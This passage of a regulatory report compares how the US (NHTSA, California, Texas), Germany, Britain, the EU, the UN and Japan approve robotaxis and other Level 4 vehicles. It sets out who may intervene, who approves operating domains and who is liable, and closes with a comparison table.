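The public evidence supports NHTSA's likely objection. The agency has proposed limiting the brake pedal requirement to vehicles with driving controls, which suggests that the present requirement applies to every car. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA said existing standards remain in force until the rewriting is complete. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it. Tesla's full argument remains confidential,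 so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can judge it.

Zoox tried the same approach in 2022, when it certified its own robotaxi. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox said it had done so in good faith and on a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged NHTSA's view that they required some hand and foot controls, along with wipers and mirrors, even in a vehicle driven only by an ADS. NHTSA closed its investigation after granting the demonstration exemption of August 2025, which required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met all the standards. The settlement shows how NHTSA read its rules, but it produced no court ruling that would bind Tesla.

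If NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification, the company could ask for an exemption. A rule the agency announced on 30 July lets it extend exemptions to vehicles already built, which would help with the first 1,000 Cybercabs, but the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would apply. Finishing the new brake rule would not be enough, because the Cybercab also lacks mirrors and NHTSA had only announced plans to change the mirror standard. The issue will become more urgent if Tesla delivers the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, as it aims to.

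### State permits in California and Texas

A federal exemption lets a company deploy a vehicle but doesn't authorise a taxi service in any city. Smart Cities Dive reported that, after NHTSA's decision, Zoox was still working with Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides.

California divides regulation of driverless vehicles between two agencies. One of them, the DMV, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To deploy, a company must describe the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside that domain, and show that it meets federal standards or has an exemption. The company must also have $5 million in insurance or equivalent security. The DMV approves expansions of the ODD and can restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

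The California Public Utilities Commission separately licenses companies to carry passengers. Its pilot permits do not allow fares, so a company needs a deployment permit from the commission before it can charge. The commission can amend, suspend or revoke the pilot permit it issued to Zoox, Zoox can't transfer the permit without permission, and the permit does not by itself allow trips into airports (CPUC, 2025).

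Texas, where Tesla launched the Cybercab, requires less. Until recently, companies needed no special state permit, but a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, now requires them to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. A company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails, and have a recording device and insurance. It must also provide a plan for emergency responders. The department can restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

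California and Texas differ mainly in how much the state examines before a service starts. A company that wants to add freeways in California needs the DMV's approval for the larger ODD. In Texas, the company decides, and the state can intervene if the vehicles turn out to be dangerous. The Texan approach lets a safe service grow faster, but it may also let vehicles with a weakness like Waymo's difficulty with closed lanes operate on more roads before a regulator examines the problem.

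Texas also requires vehicles to comply with federal standards or have an exemption, so whether the Cybercab can legally carry paying passengers there depends partly on the certification that NHTSA is auditing.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and authorise manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously or drive it.

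Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line. Under the Act, the ADS must put the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, suggest a way past and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The vehicle can go if the supervisor approves, but the ADS must still check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. Waymo's remote assistance works similarly, but German law requires a human decision before the vehicle breaks an ordinary traffic rule.

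The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers when the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. An ordinance issued in 2022 set qualifications for the job, including technical training and a driving licence. Remote driving is a separate activity, which companies have been able to try under another ordinance since December 2025.

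If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This rule keeps vehicles from driving unsupervised, but it is less safe when a mobile network fails than when a single vehicle loses its link, because an entire fleet could stop at once. If a power cut like San Francisco's also broke the link, vehicles that could handle dark traffic signals would still have to pull over.

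Two authorities share approval of the ODD. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle and the conditions in which it can drive itself, while the responsible authority in each state approves the roads where the vehicle may do so. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must maintain it and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties.

The keeper also pays for most harm, even if it was not at fault. The Act limits this strict liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident involving autonomous driving, twice the usual amount. A victim may recover more by proving fault or a product defect. Compulsory insurance also covers the supervisor, who can be liable for their own mistakes.

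### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, legal roles depend on whether somebody aboard is meant to be able to take over. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but isn't driving. They can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and for taking over after a transition demand. If they ignore the demand, their immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out.

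A car without controls can't have a user-in-charge, because nobody inside can drive it. It would need approval for journeys without one, and a licensed operator to oversee them. The Act makes this operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. It leaves details such as staffing and remote controls to regulations, so it does not specify whether the operator must be able to steer the vehicle or only advise it.

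The Secretary of State for Transport authorises a vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, so the approved ODD is part of the legal permission to drive. The vehicle must also pass a test of whether it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles for that test must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is more demanding than matching the average for all drivers, which includes crashes by people who were drunk or asleep.

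Each authorised vehicle also has an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how it drives. This will often be the manufacturer or the developer of the ADS. If the vehicle runs a red light, the government can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its senior managers can also face criminal charges for withholding safety information or giving false safety information.

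Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The injured person therefore does not have to work out which of these companies was at fault. This is simpler than suing a software developer, but it relies on the insurer having access to the vehicle's data.

The government planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow small passenger services from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act. A taxi-like service needs the local taxi licensing authority's consent to get a permit, which gives cities a say that Californian cities don't have.

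### The European Union's vehicle approval

Regulation 2022/1426 sets common EU rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in August 2022, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area, vehicles that travel between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. Approvals were limited to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. In March 2025, the European Commission promised to raise these limits and allow more uses.

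The EU regulation doesn't require every vehicle to have a human supervisor. The maker explains in its safety concept whether the vehicle needs an operator on board or a "remote intervention operator". A remote operator may help the vehicle but may not drive it, so the ADS must stay in charge of the driving. Passengers must be able to ask the vehicle to stop, which it does through a minimal risk manoeuvre. For vehicles approved under these rules, this requirement settles a question that NHTSA left open in its brake proposal.

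The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, and a national approval authority checks that the automated driving system can handle it. The approval is valid across the EU, but each country controls where services may run. An EU-approved shuttle in Germany would still need a German authority to approve its operating area.

The regulation makes the maker responsible for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life and for reporting serious incidents. Compensation mostly depends on national law. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive should make it easier for victims to claim against the maker when a software update causes a crash.

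### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The other is a global technical regulation that can also be used by countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA says the United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and Europe.

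Robotaxi companies don't yet have to follow either the UN regulation or the global technical regulation. The UN regulation can take effect only after a notification period of about six months, so it is unlikely to apply before early 2027. A country that voted for the global technical regulation has to begin considering it for its own law but doesn't have to adopt it.

The draft NHTSA published for comment in January required a safety case and covered how the ADS drives and interacts with its users, the maker's safety management, testing, and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. The rules apply to vehicles and their makers, so each country must still decide who may run a service and who pays for a crash. Whether a person needs to intervene depends on how the maker has designed the vehicle, and the approval authority must judge whether the ADS is safe in the ODD the maker has declared.

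The United States may find it difficult to adopt the safety case. Federal standards must be objective, with tests, such as measuring stopping distance, that let a manufacturer determine for itself whether it complies. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. NHTSA could turn parts of the UN rules into tests, such as whether a vehicle stops for a pedestrian in set conditions, but it would lose some of the breadth that makes a safety case useful.

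A House committee's draft bill of May 2026 would have required a safety case for commercial vehicles, in which the maker would describe the ODD and explain how the ADS recognises its limits. Baker Donelson reports that Congress's work on automated vehicles appears to have stalled.

### Japan's Level 4 permit

Japan has allowed Level 4 services under its Road Traffic Act since April 2023. As in Germany, one authority assesses the vehicle and another assesses the service. The transport ministry approves the ADS together with its "driving environment conditions", which are effectively its ODD. Each prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, then decides whether a company may run the vehicle on a particular route or in a particular area.

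The commission must consult the local mayor. For a passenger or delivery service, it also considers whether the service would benefit local residents. A safe robotaxi service that only added to traffic might therefore have trouble getting a permit, whereas a shuttle in a village with no bus drivers would have a good case for one.

The operator must appoint a supervisor for each service, either on board or remote. A remote supervisor needs working video and sound, and must end the automated trip if the monitoring equipment fails. The vehicle must stop safely by itself when it leaves its approved conditions, so the supervisor doesn't act as a fallback driver. After a crash, the supervisor must make sure that someone helps the injured, deals with any danger on the road and informs the police. A remotely supervised service therefore needs staff who can travel to the scene.

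The company must also submit its operating plan to the commission before the service begins. A review of such a plan might have exposed the poor planning of the crossing in the Tokyo Paralympic village.

The commission can order improvements, suspend the permit or revoke it. The company running the vehicle is normally liable for injuries unless it can prove that it was not at fault and that the vehicle had no defect. Few companies could prove both after an ADS error.

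### Who can intervene, who approves and who answers

The table compares the rules for Level 4 vehicles, except for the first British row, which covers vehicles with a user-in-charge.

| Rules | Who must be able to intervene | With what powers | Who approves the ODD or operating limits | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, Zoox exemption | Remote assistants in the United States | Advise the ADS; NHTSA can order the fleet to cease | NHTSA, through the operational authorization | Zoox, to NHTSA; state law decides compensation |
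| US federal, vehicle that meets all standards | Nobody specified | None specified | No federal approval | The manufacturer, for defects and non-compliance |
| California | The company's remote staff | Immobilise the vehicle, let a responder move it, or direct it to move | The DMV | The permit holder, to the state; courts decide compensation |
| Texas | Nobody specified | None specified | No advance approval; the state can impose restrictions | The authorised company, to the state; courts decide compensation |
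| Germany | The technical supervisor | Authorise manoeuvres and switch off automated driving | The federal authority for the vehicle, a state-level one for the roads | The keeper first; the supervisor and maker for their own failings |
| Britain, with a user-in-charge | The user-in-charge | Drive, after a transition demand or by choice | The Secretary of State | The self-driving entity for the driving; the insurer pays victims first |
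| Britain, without a user-in-charge | The licensed operator | Detect and respond to problems, with details left to regulations | The Secretary of State | The self-driving entity for the driving, the operator for oversight; the insurer pays victims first |
| European Union | An on-board or remote operator, if the safety concept needs one | Assist the ADS, but not drive remotely | A national approval authority for the ADS; each country for local operation | The maker for the vehicle; national law decides most compensation |
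| UN rules, adopted but not yet in force | Depends on the maker's design | Depends on the maker's design | The national authority, where a country approves vehicles before sale | The maker for the vehicle; national law decides compensation |
| Japan | The supervisor, on board or remote | End the automated trip and organise help after a crash | The transport ministry for the ADS, the prefectural commission for the service | The company that runs the service |
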